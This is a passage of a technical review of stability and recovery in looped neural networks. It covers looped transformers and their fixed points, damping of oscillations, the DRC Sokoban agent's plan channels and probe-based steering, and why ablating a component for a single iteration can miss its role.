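A looped transformer can settle on a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues trained single-layer looped transformers to add four-digit numbers in four iterations, then ran them for more iterations. In models with pre-norm, the state grew until accuracy collapsed. Outer normalisation kept the state bounded, but the models settled into states from which the readout gave wrong sums. Adding a separate layer after the loop made the end states cluster more tightly but did not improve the answers.

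The end states may have been poor partly because these models have no input injection and partly because they never ran for more than four iterations in training.

Training with random numbers of iterations helped some of the models stay accurate when run for longer. Yang and colleagues combined this with their penalty on the spectral radius, and the addition models then stayed accurate however long they ran. The same method only partly worked on Ouro. On grade-school maths problems, the original Ouro lost 20.47% from its peak accuracy by the eighth iteration. After the new training, it lost 8.26%, and its peak was 4.01% higher.

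### Puzzle solvers: three conditions for a useful fixed point

Some studies, such as Buehlmaier's and those of Krishna and colleagues, directly test whether small looped models recover from perturbation. Labovich asks which designs make fixed points possible. He trained single-layer looped transformers on Sudoku, chess and prefix sums with at most 30 iterations, then tested them on harder problems with 500 iterations.

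Two of Labovich's three conditions are that the fixed point attracts nearby states, which requires a spectral radius below 1, and that it depends on the input. Without injection, these two conditions conflict, because an attracting fixed point erases the small differences between starting states that carry the input. Labovich proves that the effect of small input changes then shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations, which leaves training almost no signal about how the answer should depend on the problem. With injection, the end state can depend smoothly on the input while small changes to the starting state still die out. This is path independence only for nearby starts.

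The third condition, which Labovich calls geometry, concerns the set of weights that satisfy the other two. If that set is narrow, training can easily miss it or leave it. He compared two ways of injecting the input. External injection replaces the old state with a mixture of that state and the input. Internal injection gives the mixture only to the layer, then adds the layer's output to the unchanged old state.

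A state consisting of a single number illustrates the difference. Let g be the slope of the mixture with respect to the state, and h the slope of the layer. Without outer normalisation, one iteration multiplies a disturbance by (1 + h)g with external injection and by 1 + hg with internal injection. If g and h are both 0.1, these factors are 0.11 and 1.01. If h is −0.1, they are 0.09 and 0.99. With small weights, external injection gives almost immediate recovery, while internal injection gives very slow recovery if hg is negative and none if it is positive. Internal injection carries the whole old state forward, including any damage, so recovery depends on the layer subtracting that damage.

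Outer normalisation gives the network another way to shrink disturbances. Labovich checked convergence on five of the easier Sudoku puzzles for each design and measured accuracy on 10,000 harder ones. These are some of his single-layer models:

| Outer normalisation | Injection | Learning rate | Puzzles on which it settled | Average spectral radius | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
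| Yes | Internal | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | 0.89 | 37.1% |
| Yes | External | 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 | 16.2% |
| No | External | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 | 21.0% |
| No | External | 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.0% |
| No | Internal | 0.001 | 0 of 5 | – | 1.6% |

A small disturbance takes about 17 iterations to halve in the slowest direction at a spectral radius of 0.96, and about six at 0.89. When Labovich left normalisation out of the calculation at the same end states, the radius rose from 0.89 to 3.96 in the model with internal injection and from 0.96 to 5.59 in the one with external injection. Normalisation therefore made these fixed points attracting. Across all his settings, the best model with outer normalisation beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on hard Sudoku puzzles and 4.5 on chess.

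In this table, models that settled more often were not consistently more accurate. The most accurate model settled on two of the five puzzles, while a model that settled on four solved no hard puzzles. Five puzzles are too few for a precise comparison, and they were easier than the puzzles used to measure accuracy. Labovich treats the three conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

The same experiments show that measuring only one part of a block can give a misleading estimate of recovery. In Labovich's Sudoku models, the matrix that carries the old state into the next iteration had a spectral radius as high as 3.90 when the full block's was 0.96, and as low as 0.63 when the full block's was 0.93. That matrix leaves out the effect of attention and other layers, which also depend on the state. Blayney and colleagues report a spectral radius of 0.48 for Retrofitted Llama, but only for the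 corresponding matrix, so the figure doesn't give a recovery time for the language model.

### Damping an oscillation

Some puzzle solvers circle around a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi and colleagues observed this in their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a looped transformer with about 7 million parameters that stops when its state has almost stopped changing, so an oscillation can keep it running. Their remedy is damping, the partial step towards the block's output that Winston and Kolter's simplest solver also takes:

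z(t+1) = ηf(x, z(t)) + (1 − η)z(t)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1. Damping does not change the fixed points, since a state that f leaves unchanged is also unchanged by the mixture. But it does change how disturbances shrink, because an eigenvalue λ of the block becomes 1 − η(1 − λ).

Movahedi and colleagues' theorem requires every eigenvalue at the fixed point to have a real part below 1. If this holds, every sufficiently small η makes the fixed point attract nearby states. For example, an eigenvalue of −1.2 makes a disturbance grow and switch sides at each step, but η = 0.5 changes the eigenvalue to −0.1. The pair 0.5 ± i makes the state spiral outwards because its absolute value is 1.12, and the same damping reduces this to 0.90. An eigenvalue of 1.2 falls only to 1.1, and no η brings it below 1. The block pushes the state steadily away in one direction, and smaller steps still move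 it that way.

Damping also slows convergence in directions where disturbances already decay quickly. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 0, which removes a disturbance in one iteration, becomes 0.9. FPRM's solver therefore multiplies η by a factor below 1 only when a set number of iterations pass without the residual reaching a new minimum.

This rule could interfere with recovery. If an experimenter damages the state late in a run, when the residual is already small, the residual jumps. Until it falls below its old minimum, the solver counts every iteration as a lack of progress and keeps cutting η. The smaller steps might slow the network's recovery or prevent it entirely. A test of the block itself would have to reset η after the disturbance or hold it constant.

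Damping also does not select correct answers. It can turn a wrong fixed point into an attractor if that point repels the state only because of an oscillation.

### Removing an oscillation once

In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) intervened directly on such an oscillation. They studied FPRM and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver with two connected recurrent modules that update at different rates. The slow oscillation flips from side to side in FPRM and spirals in HRM.

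Their theory describes how a slowly decaying oscillation affects the rest of the state. Suppose the state has an oscillating part u and another part e, both measured relative to the fixed point. Each iteration multiplies u by −0.9 and replaces e with 0.5e + 0.7u. Without u, e would halve each time, falling from 1 to below 0.01 in seven iterations. If u also starts at 1, e takes 38 iterations because u keeps disturbing it. Starting u at 0.5 only reduces this to 31, because a smaller oscillation decays at the same rate.

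Park and Rusch made the same comparison in the trained networks. They waited until an ordinary run was close to a fixed point with the right answer, then multiplied the oscillating part of the state by 1, 0.5 or 0 and left the rest unchanged. The network then ran without further intervention. They predicted the effect from the Jacobian at the fixed point, without fitting anything to the later states.

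In FPRM, the predictions closely matched the size and time course of the effect on the rest of the state, as well as the change in settling time. Removing the oscillation made the network settle sooner without changing its answer. The predictions were similarly accurate for HRM's spiral. This is good evidence that linearisation can predict recovery times in trained networks, at least close to the fixed point. Park and Rusch focused on cases where the oscillation decayed more slowly than everything else, as their theory requires.

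The intervention was a mild test of recovery. It moved the state closer to the fixed point instead of adding damage, and it came when the network had already nearly settled. It therefore doesn't show how far the state could move away and still return.

Zeroing the oscillating part once is also a single-iteration ablation, and it didn't change the answer. But FPRM performed worse at its task when Park and Rusch persistently suppressed an alternating component before the model's output had stabilised. So the oscillation can help solve a puzzle, even though removing it once, near the end, does no harm. The two interventions differed in both timing and duration, so it is unclear which difference explains the worse performance.

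Because some oscillations are useful, Park and Rusch did not try to remove them all. They designed a model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, in which certain rotations of the state do not affect the information relevant to the puzzle. The state can keep rotating while that information settles. A disturbance that changes only the rotation could leave the raw state permanently different from that of an undisturbed copy, so researchers would have to ignore these rotations when testing whether the model had recovered.

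### Several starts and wrong end points

Restarting a network from distant states tests recovery more severely than a small push near the fixed point. The test is unnecessary if the design guarantees a single attractor. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) modifies FPRM so that each token's vector always has length 1 and stays on the surface of a sphere. Before each application of the block, the model moves every vector a fraction λ of the way along the surface towards the input (this λ is not an eigenvalue).

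They prove that a fixed point always exists, and that damping stabilises it under a condition on the eigenvalues like the one for FPRM. If λ is large enough, there is only one fixed point and the model reaches it from any starting state. This guarantee becomes easier to obtain as the model keeps less of its previous state. At λ = 1, the model would replace the state with the input before every application of the block, so one iteration would remove any damage. But the model would also lose all its intermediate work, and repeating the block would achieve nothing.

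The spherical model solved 96.6% of the puzzles in a hard Sudoku test set. It starts from a random state, so this accuracy is indirect evidence about path independence. If every run drew a new starting state and reached the same accuracy, any two runs would both be right on at least 93.2% of puzzles. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the wrong runs would agree with each other, or whether the trained λ is large enough for the guarantee.

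Equilibrium Reasoners, another recent design, run from several starting states to find better answers. According to Park and Rusch, training gives these models attractors meant to correspond to valid solutions, and starting from multiple states explores their basins. According to Zela and colleagues, the model starts from random states, receives noise along the way and outputs the answer from the run with the smallest residual. If such a model were fully path independent and had time to settle, all runs would end in the same place and choosing between them wouldn't help. Restarts are useful when a puzzle has several attractors, or when some runs don't settle in time.

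Choosing the run with the smallest residual works only if wrong runs tend to settle less completely than right ones. This method would fail in the small looped transformer of Lai and colleagues, which had many fixed points with wrong answers early in training, because the residual is zero at every fixed point. In the spherical model, the angles between the settled state and the input predicted whether a Sudoku answer was correct, so the end state can contain information about errors that the residual doesn't.

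## Does an agent that plans in Sokoban repair its plan?

The DRC agent often replaces a bad plan with a better one, but the experiments on it don't show how well it recovers when its plan is damaged at a single tick. Researchers have given the agent extra time, steered its plans and erased them at every move. In some levels, the agent dropped a false plan once researchers stopped forcing that plan on it. In others, one intervention at the start determined the route it took. The agent must act after every third tick, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

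### The game and the network

Guez and colleagues generated levels on a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer squares are always walls, so the player has at most 8 × 8 squares to move in. Walking into a box pushes it one square. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent. It lost 0.1 points per move, gained 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and had 120 moves when tested. A detour therefore lowers the score only slightly, but pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

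The version that most of these studies examine is DRC(3,3), which has three ConvLSTM layers and runs three ticks per move. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, x, and every layer receives x at every tick. Each layer also receives its own output from the previous tick and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer receives the top layer's previous output instead. If f is one tick, the state after move t is

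s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), x(t)), x(t)), x(t))

After the third tick, the readout chooses an action from the top layer's output. In the original design, it also uses the encoded board. The state s(t) carries over to the next move and consists of each layer's output h and cell state c, the internal memory of a ConvLSTM. In every layer, h and c each have 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square.

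The agent therefore has input injection, which the maze solvers needed to recover. The board contains everything relevant to the puzzle, so a network could in principle plan again at every move without remembering its old plan.

Some networks play Sokoban quite well without carrying state between moves. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC with one layer and one tick, and reset its state at every move. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They used this agent to find harder levels, classing a new level as "medium" only if the agent failed it ten times. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network that carries no state between moves. It solved 97.9% of ordinary test levels and 59.4% of medium ones, compared with 99.3% and 76.6% for their DRC(3,3).

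Success on ordinary levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent has preserved its plan. Medium levels are a better test, although a network without memory can solve more than half of them too.

### How the network builds and maintains a plan

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues analysed the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 study and found that individual channels represent the plan. In a "box right" channel, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the 96 channels in the three layers' outputs, 59 are "path channels" like this one: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark targets, eight represent the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

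Some path channels mainly predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. They store the plan for the second push until the first is done, and then that plan moves into a short-term channel.

A plan starts when kernels (small filters) applied to the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. The network receives the board at every tick, so these kernels could begin to replace an erased plan almost immediately.

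Other kernels extend the plan from square to square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and are stronger when they continue in a straight line than when they turn. Together with the starting kernels, these extending kernels are the main mechanism that could rebuild an erased route. If only the middle of a route were missing, they could fill the gap from both sides.

Rebuilding a long route would take time, because each convolution moves information by only one square in any direction. The three layers together can extend a plan by several squares per move. On one 20 × 20 level, the plan grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. At that speed, the agent might rebuild a short route within a few moves of its being erased, but nobody has timed this.

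Activation also fades with distance. On a 40 × 40 level, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. According to the paper's appendix, multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the agent solve the level, while multiplying them by 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop and made activations elsewhere change chaotically. Larger recurrent weights carry a plan further but also amplify disturbances. Contractive networks have a similar trade-off between long-range signals and fast recovery.

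Pruning removes routes that don't work. Walls produce negative activation, which the extension kernels spread back along the route. In one level, a route growing from the target hit a wall. The negative activation weakened the route back to an earlier junction, and another branch grew from there. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

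They repeated this test on moves from 512 levels. They chose moments when the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition between routes.

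Pruning could help the network recover from a disturbance that adds a false route, if that route runs into an obstacle. It can't restore an erased route, and a disturbance to the negative signals could leave a bad route in place.

The last mechanism is competition between short-term channels for different directions, which inhibit one another at the same square so that the strongest direction suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled within two steps on the one that had a slight initial advantage. When Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the kernels that connect the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

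Competition affects which plan survives a disturbance, but it can't rebuild a plan by itself. It helps remove the false route if the correct one is still stronger, but removes the correct route if the false one has become stronger. Similarly, the cube-root rule recovers from a disturbance only if the state stays on the same side of zero.

Long-term channels might also back up short-term ones, since the network already moves plans from one to the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found both kinds of path channel and the extension kernels in four other DRC(3,3) agents they had trained independently. Most of these agents also had the competition mechanism.

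### More ticks usually improve the plan

Bush and colleagues studied a different DRC(3,3), trained on 250 million moves. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a plan from the network's cell state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that the event would never happen.

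In 1,000 episodes, the agent had to stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks on an unchanged board. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became a better predictor of what the agent later did.

The decoded plans often contained mistakes, usually in the agent's walking route rather than the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues observed that later moves almost always corrected them. This is a kind of repair, but the mistakes arose while the network was still forming its plan. Damaging a finished plan may produce states that the network never enters in normal play.

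The agent can also change its plan when the level changes. Bush and colleagues give examples in which new walls block an obvious route, or walls disappear and open a better one. Like the flipped bits in the prefix-sum tests, these changes are made to the input and not to the network's state, so they don't test recovery.

Extra time also helps the agent solve levels. Guez and colleagues made their agents stand still for up to ten moves, which improved performance by about 5% on medium levels. In the 2024 study, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, but beyond 16 steps performance fell slightly.

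In one medium level, the agent without thinking steps pushed a box one square to the right. When it then tried to push a second box to its target, it blocked a third, and the level became unsolvable. With six thinking steps, it moved the second box first and solved the level.

More thinking time doesn't always help the agent. On one level from outside the training set, it succeeded with 0 to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. On another, it needed 128. The first result resembles the overthinking in maze solvers without recall, although the DRC receives the board at every tick. At least on that level, the network didn't settle permanently on a good plan.

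The agent can gain time on its own by walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and most of it begins in the first five moves. On hard levels, the plan's accuracy score averaged 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at matched moments outside one. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per move inside the circle and 0.60 outside. The experiments don't test whether damage to the plan also makes the agent pace, which would give the network more ticks to repair the plan before the next push.

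The researchers did run a mild test of whether different histories lead to the same behaviour. Just as the agent was about to walk in a circle of N moves, they made it stand still for N moves instead. In at least 60% of levels, its path then matched the one it had taken after the circle for at least 30 moves. The network sees the player in a series of different positions during a circle, so the two versions probably passed through different hidden states. They often led to the same moves anyway, which suggests some convergence.

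However, both versions began with the same plan and had the same number of ticks and the same box positions, so they differed much less than if the state had been replaced with noise or with the state from another level. The remaining levels are also hard to interpret, because two different paths can both be correct.

### What happens when the steering stops?

To show that the decoded plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. They then rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type.

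The researchers steered the agent by adding vectors from the probes to its cell state. One set of vectors marked squares on the short route as "never", meaning the agent would not use them. Another set pointed the agent or the box towards the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

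| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better, which is good evidence that the agent acts on these representations. But Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors again at every move, and repeated the directional vector until the agent entered the chosen square or pushed the box off it. If the network repaired its plan between moves, the next intervention would have undone the repair. We therefore can't tell from these success rates how long a plan would stay changed after a single intervention.

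In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to edit the planned direction of a box, changing the state only as much as needed to reach a chosen probe reading. After the edit, the box went in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

Many of the failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped a box, for example by pushing it against a wall it later had to leave. This could mean the network rejects some bad plans almost immediately. The researchers suggest the edits may also have failed because they changed only one square, and the rest of the state still contained the original plan, which contradicted the edit.

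When the researchers steered the agent towards a worse plan and then stopped, it formed a better plan "in most cases" and followed it. They don't give a count. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four moves. From the fifth move on, the agent took a simpler route.

This is the most direct evidence that the DRC can discard a plan that researchers have put into its state. However, it does not test recovery from erasure, because much of the original plan may have survived at other squares. The board had also changed by the fifth move, so the agent could not simply return to its original plan.

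The result was different when two routes were equally good. Without intervention, the agent walked three steps to the right, went back to the start and then took the left route. When the researchers edited its state to favour one route on the first move only, it followed that route from then on. The agent still did what the level required, and without the wasted steps, so the success rate alone would not have shown the change.

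In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues directly tested the effect of the starting state. They built a level with two routes from a box to a target, of lengths 13 and 7, and wrote both into the starting hidden state with the last two squares of each missing. The network completed both routes, then kept the longer one and removed the shorter. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

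The board was the same in both cases, but the starting state determined which plan survived. This is a counterexample to path independence, at least over the period in which the researchers tracked the plan. The result comes from only one specially built level, but it fits the competition mechanism, which does not compare the routes' lengths once one has suppressed the other.

The DRC thus seems better at removing plans that conflict with the board or with the rest of its state than at returning to a particular plan. If a disturbance replaces one workable route with another, the network may not switch back.

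### Erasing the plan at every move

The ablations in the 2025 study test whether path channels need to retain the plan. The researchers set a channel's earlier value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation, so it kept information from one step but nothing older. They call this a "single-step cache" ablation, where "single-step" refers to how much history remains, not how often they disabled the channels.

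They describe the purpose as removing a channel's ability to store a plan across several steps. That requires them to repeat the operation throughout a level, so this is a sustained ablation. They measured the effect on medium levels:

| Channels without long-term history | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8% |
| Randomly chosen path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4% |
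| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9% |

When the ablation covered only some of the path channels, the others made up for little of the loss. Ablating the random group, which contained 63% of the path channels, caused 72% of the full drop. The drop would have been much smaller if the other 22 could easily have taken over, so the channels apparently aren't interchangeable, even though many represent the same direction.

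Even with all 59 path channels affected, the agent still solved some levels. The intact network solved 76.6% of medium levels in the 2024 study, so the agent would have solved about 19% if the 57.6% drop is in percentage points, or about 32% if the drop is relative. The network may have built enough of a plan from recent information to solve these levels. It also had the full history of the other 37 channels, and some medium levels need little memory.

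In a harsher test, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of the network's computation with their average values. They did this in all three layers at the first tick of every move and let the other two ticks run normally. Replacing the cell states reduced performance by 21.28%. Replacing the forget gates, which control how much of the cell states the network keeps, reduced it by only 2.66%. When they replaced the outputs h, which the paper calls the hidden state, the agent solved no levels.

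h matters more than the cell state because it carries most of the information from earlier ticks. Two normal ticks with a full view of the board were not enough to make up for the damage, since the network still failed completely. The DRC had learned to depend on a remembered state, although the ResNet shows that not every level requires one.

But this test leaves the network no time for a slower repair. Suppose it needed five ticks to recover after losing h. Under this ablation it would get two normal ticks, lose h again at the start of the next move, and never recover. If the researchers had replaced h only once, the network would have had five normal ticks by the end of the following move. Average values may also be far from any state that occurs in play, so recovering from them could be harder than recovering from simple erasure.

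Replacing any one of the other three gates at the first tick of every move had the same effect as replacing h, and the agent solved no levels. These gates help compute the new state but don't store the plan between moves, so a large effect from an ablation doesn't by itself show where the network keeps its memory.

### Why a game is harder than a maze

The steering results show that the DRC sometimes discards a false plan, and the two-route levels show that it sometimes keeps a change. These experiments don't measure how often either happens in ordinary levels or how many ticks it takes. None of them measures an AA score for the DRC, or damages its state at one tick and then tracks its recovery.

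These measurements are harder to make in Sokoban than they were for maze solvers, which researchers could run on the same maze for as long as they liked. The best maze solver needed about 29 iterations to recover from a state swap, and the DRC makes nine or ten moves in that many iterations. The networks and puzzles differ too much to predict the DRC's recovery time from this figure, but even a much faster recovery could take several moves.

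The board also changes while the network recovers. After each planned move, kernels that detect the new positions of the agent and boxes remove the completed step from the plan. Even an undamaged state therefore changes throughout the level, and a damaged state has to recover to one that fits the current board. Returning to the state from before the damage would bring back steps the agent has already taken.

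One way to judge recovery is to compare the damaged network with an undisturbed copy. This works as long as both make the same moves. Once their moves differ, they receive different boards as input, and their states should differ even if both have good plans. Most levels can probably be solved in more than one order or by more than one route, unlike the mazes of Bansal and colleagues, which had only one correct path.

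The most serious difference is that the agent can't undo some of its actions. If damage causes one wrong step on empty floor, the agent can step back, losing two moves and 0.2 points in total. If it makes the agent push a box into a corner that isn't a target, the level can't be solved. The network might restore every path channel at the next tick, but the restored plan would be for the board as it was before the push. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when a level becomes unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out.

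The effect of a disturbance therefore depends on when it occurs. Suppose the network needs six ticks to repair its plan. It will finish in time if the agent makes at least two harmless moves before its next push. But if the next action is a push, the network has at most three ticks, or none if the disturbance occurs at the last tick.

Some channels matter only at that last moment. Four of them spread the next move across the whole grid for the readout. By changing these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different action in 99.7% of cases. These channels store no long-term plan, but a brief error in them just before a push could still make the agent fail the level.

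The share of levels solved thus depends on both the network's recovery and the agent's luck with timing. An agent could fail a level even if its state recovered one tick after a bad push. It could also solve a level with a damaged plan, because the damage affected a route it didn't need until much later or the new route worked just as well.

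## What does it show when ablating one iteration changes nothing?

If a path-independent network runs for long enough, disabling any component at a single iteration leaves the final answer unchanged, whether the network needs that component or never uses it. Finding no effect is therefore a sign that the network recovers, but it doesn't show whether the component matters.

### Why every component gives the same result

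Suppose a network runs for 50 iterations and a researcher disables one component at iteration 10 only. That iteration then produces a different state than it otherwise would. From iteration 11 on, the weights and input are the same as in an ordinary run, so the ablation affects the rest of the run only through the changed state. In effect, the researcher has restarted the network from an unusual state with 40 iterations left.

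If the network is path independent and 40 iterations are enough for it to recover, the answer is the same as without the ablation. This is true whatever the component does, and it would also be true if the ablation disabled every component at once or erased the whole state.

The argument has four premises. After the ablation, the network must run normally and still receive its input. It must be path independent on that input. It must have enough iterations left to recover. Nothing outside the network can have changed in the meantime, for example because an agent acted on a partly repaired plan.

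The final answer can be independent of an ablated component even when each state depends on the one before it, all the way back to that component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since without it the hiker would have lived anyway. Mueller expects such chains to be common in neural networks.

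The power of a test, the probability that it detects a real effect, determines how much a researcher can learn from a null result. Suppose the researcher thinks a component is equally likely to be essential or idle, and idle components always give a null result. If essential components also give a null result 20% of the time, a null result raises the probability that this component is idle from 50% to 83%. If they do so 95% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%. If they always do, the test has no power and the probability stays at 50%.

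### A planner in a corridor

One example is a corridor of six cells with the goal in cell 6. In each iteration, or sweep, a goal rule sets cell 6 to 1, and a copying rule sets each of the other cells to 0.9 times the value its right-hand neighbour had after the previous sweep. The values settle at 0.590, 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, from cell 1 to cell 6. They form a simple plan, because an agent anywhere in the corridor can reach the goal by moving towards higher values.

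If a researcher erases all six values once, the first sweep restores the 1 in cell 6, the second restores the 0.9 in cell 5, and so on until the sixth restores the 0.590 in cell 1. If the researcher instead permanently deletes the copying rule, every cell except the goal receives nothing and drops to 0.

We now add a tally to the planner that sums the six values at every sweep but that no other part reads. The table gives the value in cell 1 after we disable each component of the settled planner, either for one sweep or permanently.

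| Disabled component | Right after the ablated sweep | 3 sweeps later | 5 sweeps later | 10 sweeps later | 10 sweeps later, if disabled for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 |
| Goal rule | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 | 0 |
| Unread tally | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

Disabling a component for one sweep and checking ten sweeps later doesn't distinguish the rule that builds the plan from the tally that does nothing. Earlier checks give contradictory answers. When the goal rule misses a sweep, cell 6 drops to 0, and the copying rule moves this gap one cell to the left each sweep. The gap reaches cell 1 five sweeps later and disappears on the following sweep. A check at three sweeps therefore makes the copying rule look essential and the goal rule idle, while a check at five sweeps suggests the opposite.

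Buehlmaier trained a looped transformer to copy a symbol across a gap, and it works in a similar way. Its attention reaches only a short distance, so the symbol moves one position per iteration. The block receives the input at every iteration, so a new copy of the symbol starts moving each time. When Buehlmaier cut the block off from the previous state at every iteration, the symbol could no longer cross the gap. A model with the same cut but unrestricted attention still solved the task, so the cut had prevented the step-by-step movement, not removed the general ability to copy.

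That ablation was sustained. A one-iteration ablation would lose the copies already on their way, but later copies would follow, and one could still arrive in time if the ablation came early enough.

### When a premise fails

If too few iterations remain, part of the disturbance is left at the end (close to a fixed point, about Jᵏd after k iterations). The test then regains some power, because ablating different components leaves different amounts of damage. But the result also depends on how quickly the damage fades and how long it takes to reach the readout, as the corridor shows.

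If the network has several attractors, it recovers only when the ablation leaves the state in the same basin. In the cube-root rule, for example, a component that contributes 0.8 to a state of 1 would seem unimportant and one that contributes 1.2 would seem essential, because only removing the larger one takes the state below 0. A null result also doesn't rule out other basins. Anil and colleagues had to search for the starting states from which their path-dependent maze solver failed every maze, and an ordinary ablation doesn't include that search.

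Recovery can also depend on the kind of ablation. Suppose each cell in the corridor keeps its old value whenever that is larger than the new copy. This planner still rebuilds its plan after a researcher sets every value to zero, but it doesn't recover from a value that is too high. If the researcher writes a 2 into cell 3, the 2 stays there and cell 1 settles at 1.62.

In this version, disabling the copying rule after the plan is complete has no effect, even if the rule stays off permanently, because the cells keep the values it wrote earlier.

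Finally, an agent may act before its computation has recovered, and it can't undo some actions, such as a bad push in Sokoban. Suppose an agent in cell 3 of the original corridor moves after every sweep, towards the neighbouring cell with the higher value. If the copying rule misses one sweep, cells 2 and 4 are both 0, so the agent may step the wrong way. The values still recover within five sweeps, but if there is a pit in cell 2, the agent may already have fallen in.

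### The argument in looped language models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) come close to testing this argument in trained networks. They estimated how changes in a model's state affect, on average, its later states, and used the estimate to find a direction in the state for each word. They could then remove a concept by removing the part of the state along its direction.

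Ouro runs through its 48 layers four times. In a test on questions it had answered correctly, removing the concept a question was about during loops 2 to 4 left 71% of the answers correct. Removing it only during loop 2 left all 42 correct. Removing the direction of an unrelated word also left every answer correct, so the single-loop test did not distinguish a concept the model relied on from an irrelevant one.

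Ouro mostly failed to recover when Wang and Reid removed ten directions at once during loop 2, choosing those that best reconstructed the state. Only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct, while removing ten random word directions left at least 87% intact. Ouro has no input injection, so its later loops must rebuild a missing concept from whatever the ablation leaves in the state. That may be why it recovered from a narrow ablation and not from a wide one. A single-iteration test can therefore miss a component's importance even when the network is not fully path independent.

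Huginn does have input injection, and its behaviour is closer to what the argument assumes. Wang and Reid ran it for 16 iterations and, partway through, replaced the injected input with that of a prompt differing in one word. This amounts to starting the new prompt from the old prompt's state. The final answer fitted the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when the switch came at iteration 12. But the prompts were very similar, so their states may have been too. The tests therefore don't show that Huginn would recover from a more distant state.

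A lasting change to the input path was much more damaging. When Wang and Reid scaled the injected input down to a quarter or less for the rest of the run, the predicted next word changed for all eight prompts, even when only the last four iterations were affected.

### Three explanations of a null result

Ablating a component for a single iteration can have no effect because the component is unused, because another component does the same work, or because later iterations rebuild what it contributed. In the corridor example, the tally is unused. If the planner had two identical copying rules, and each cell took the larger of their results, either rule could do the work of the other. With only one copying rule, the next few sweeps rebuild the plan after the ablation.

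These explanations differ in what a designer could delete without changing the plan. Deleting the tally, or one of two identical copying rules, would leave the plan unchanged, but deleting the only copying rule would destroy the plan.

Philosophers have long discussed effects with duplicate causes. In an example Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle still breaks if only one of them is stopped, so a test that stops one person at a time would suggest that neither broke it. Mueller points out that testing a neural network's components one at a time can miss such causes, and that finding them may require disabling several components at once.

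*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Three of these heads copy the right name to the end of a sentence, and eight others are known to serve as backups. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after removing the three main heads raised the score to 0.94.

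Rebuilding in a looped network is more like a case where Suzy throws without Billy there, but throws another rock a moment later. Stopping her first throw doesn't save the bottle. A researcher who disables every possible pair of components at one iteration could still miss the cause, because the same component makes up for the lost contribution at the next iteration.

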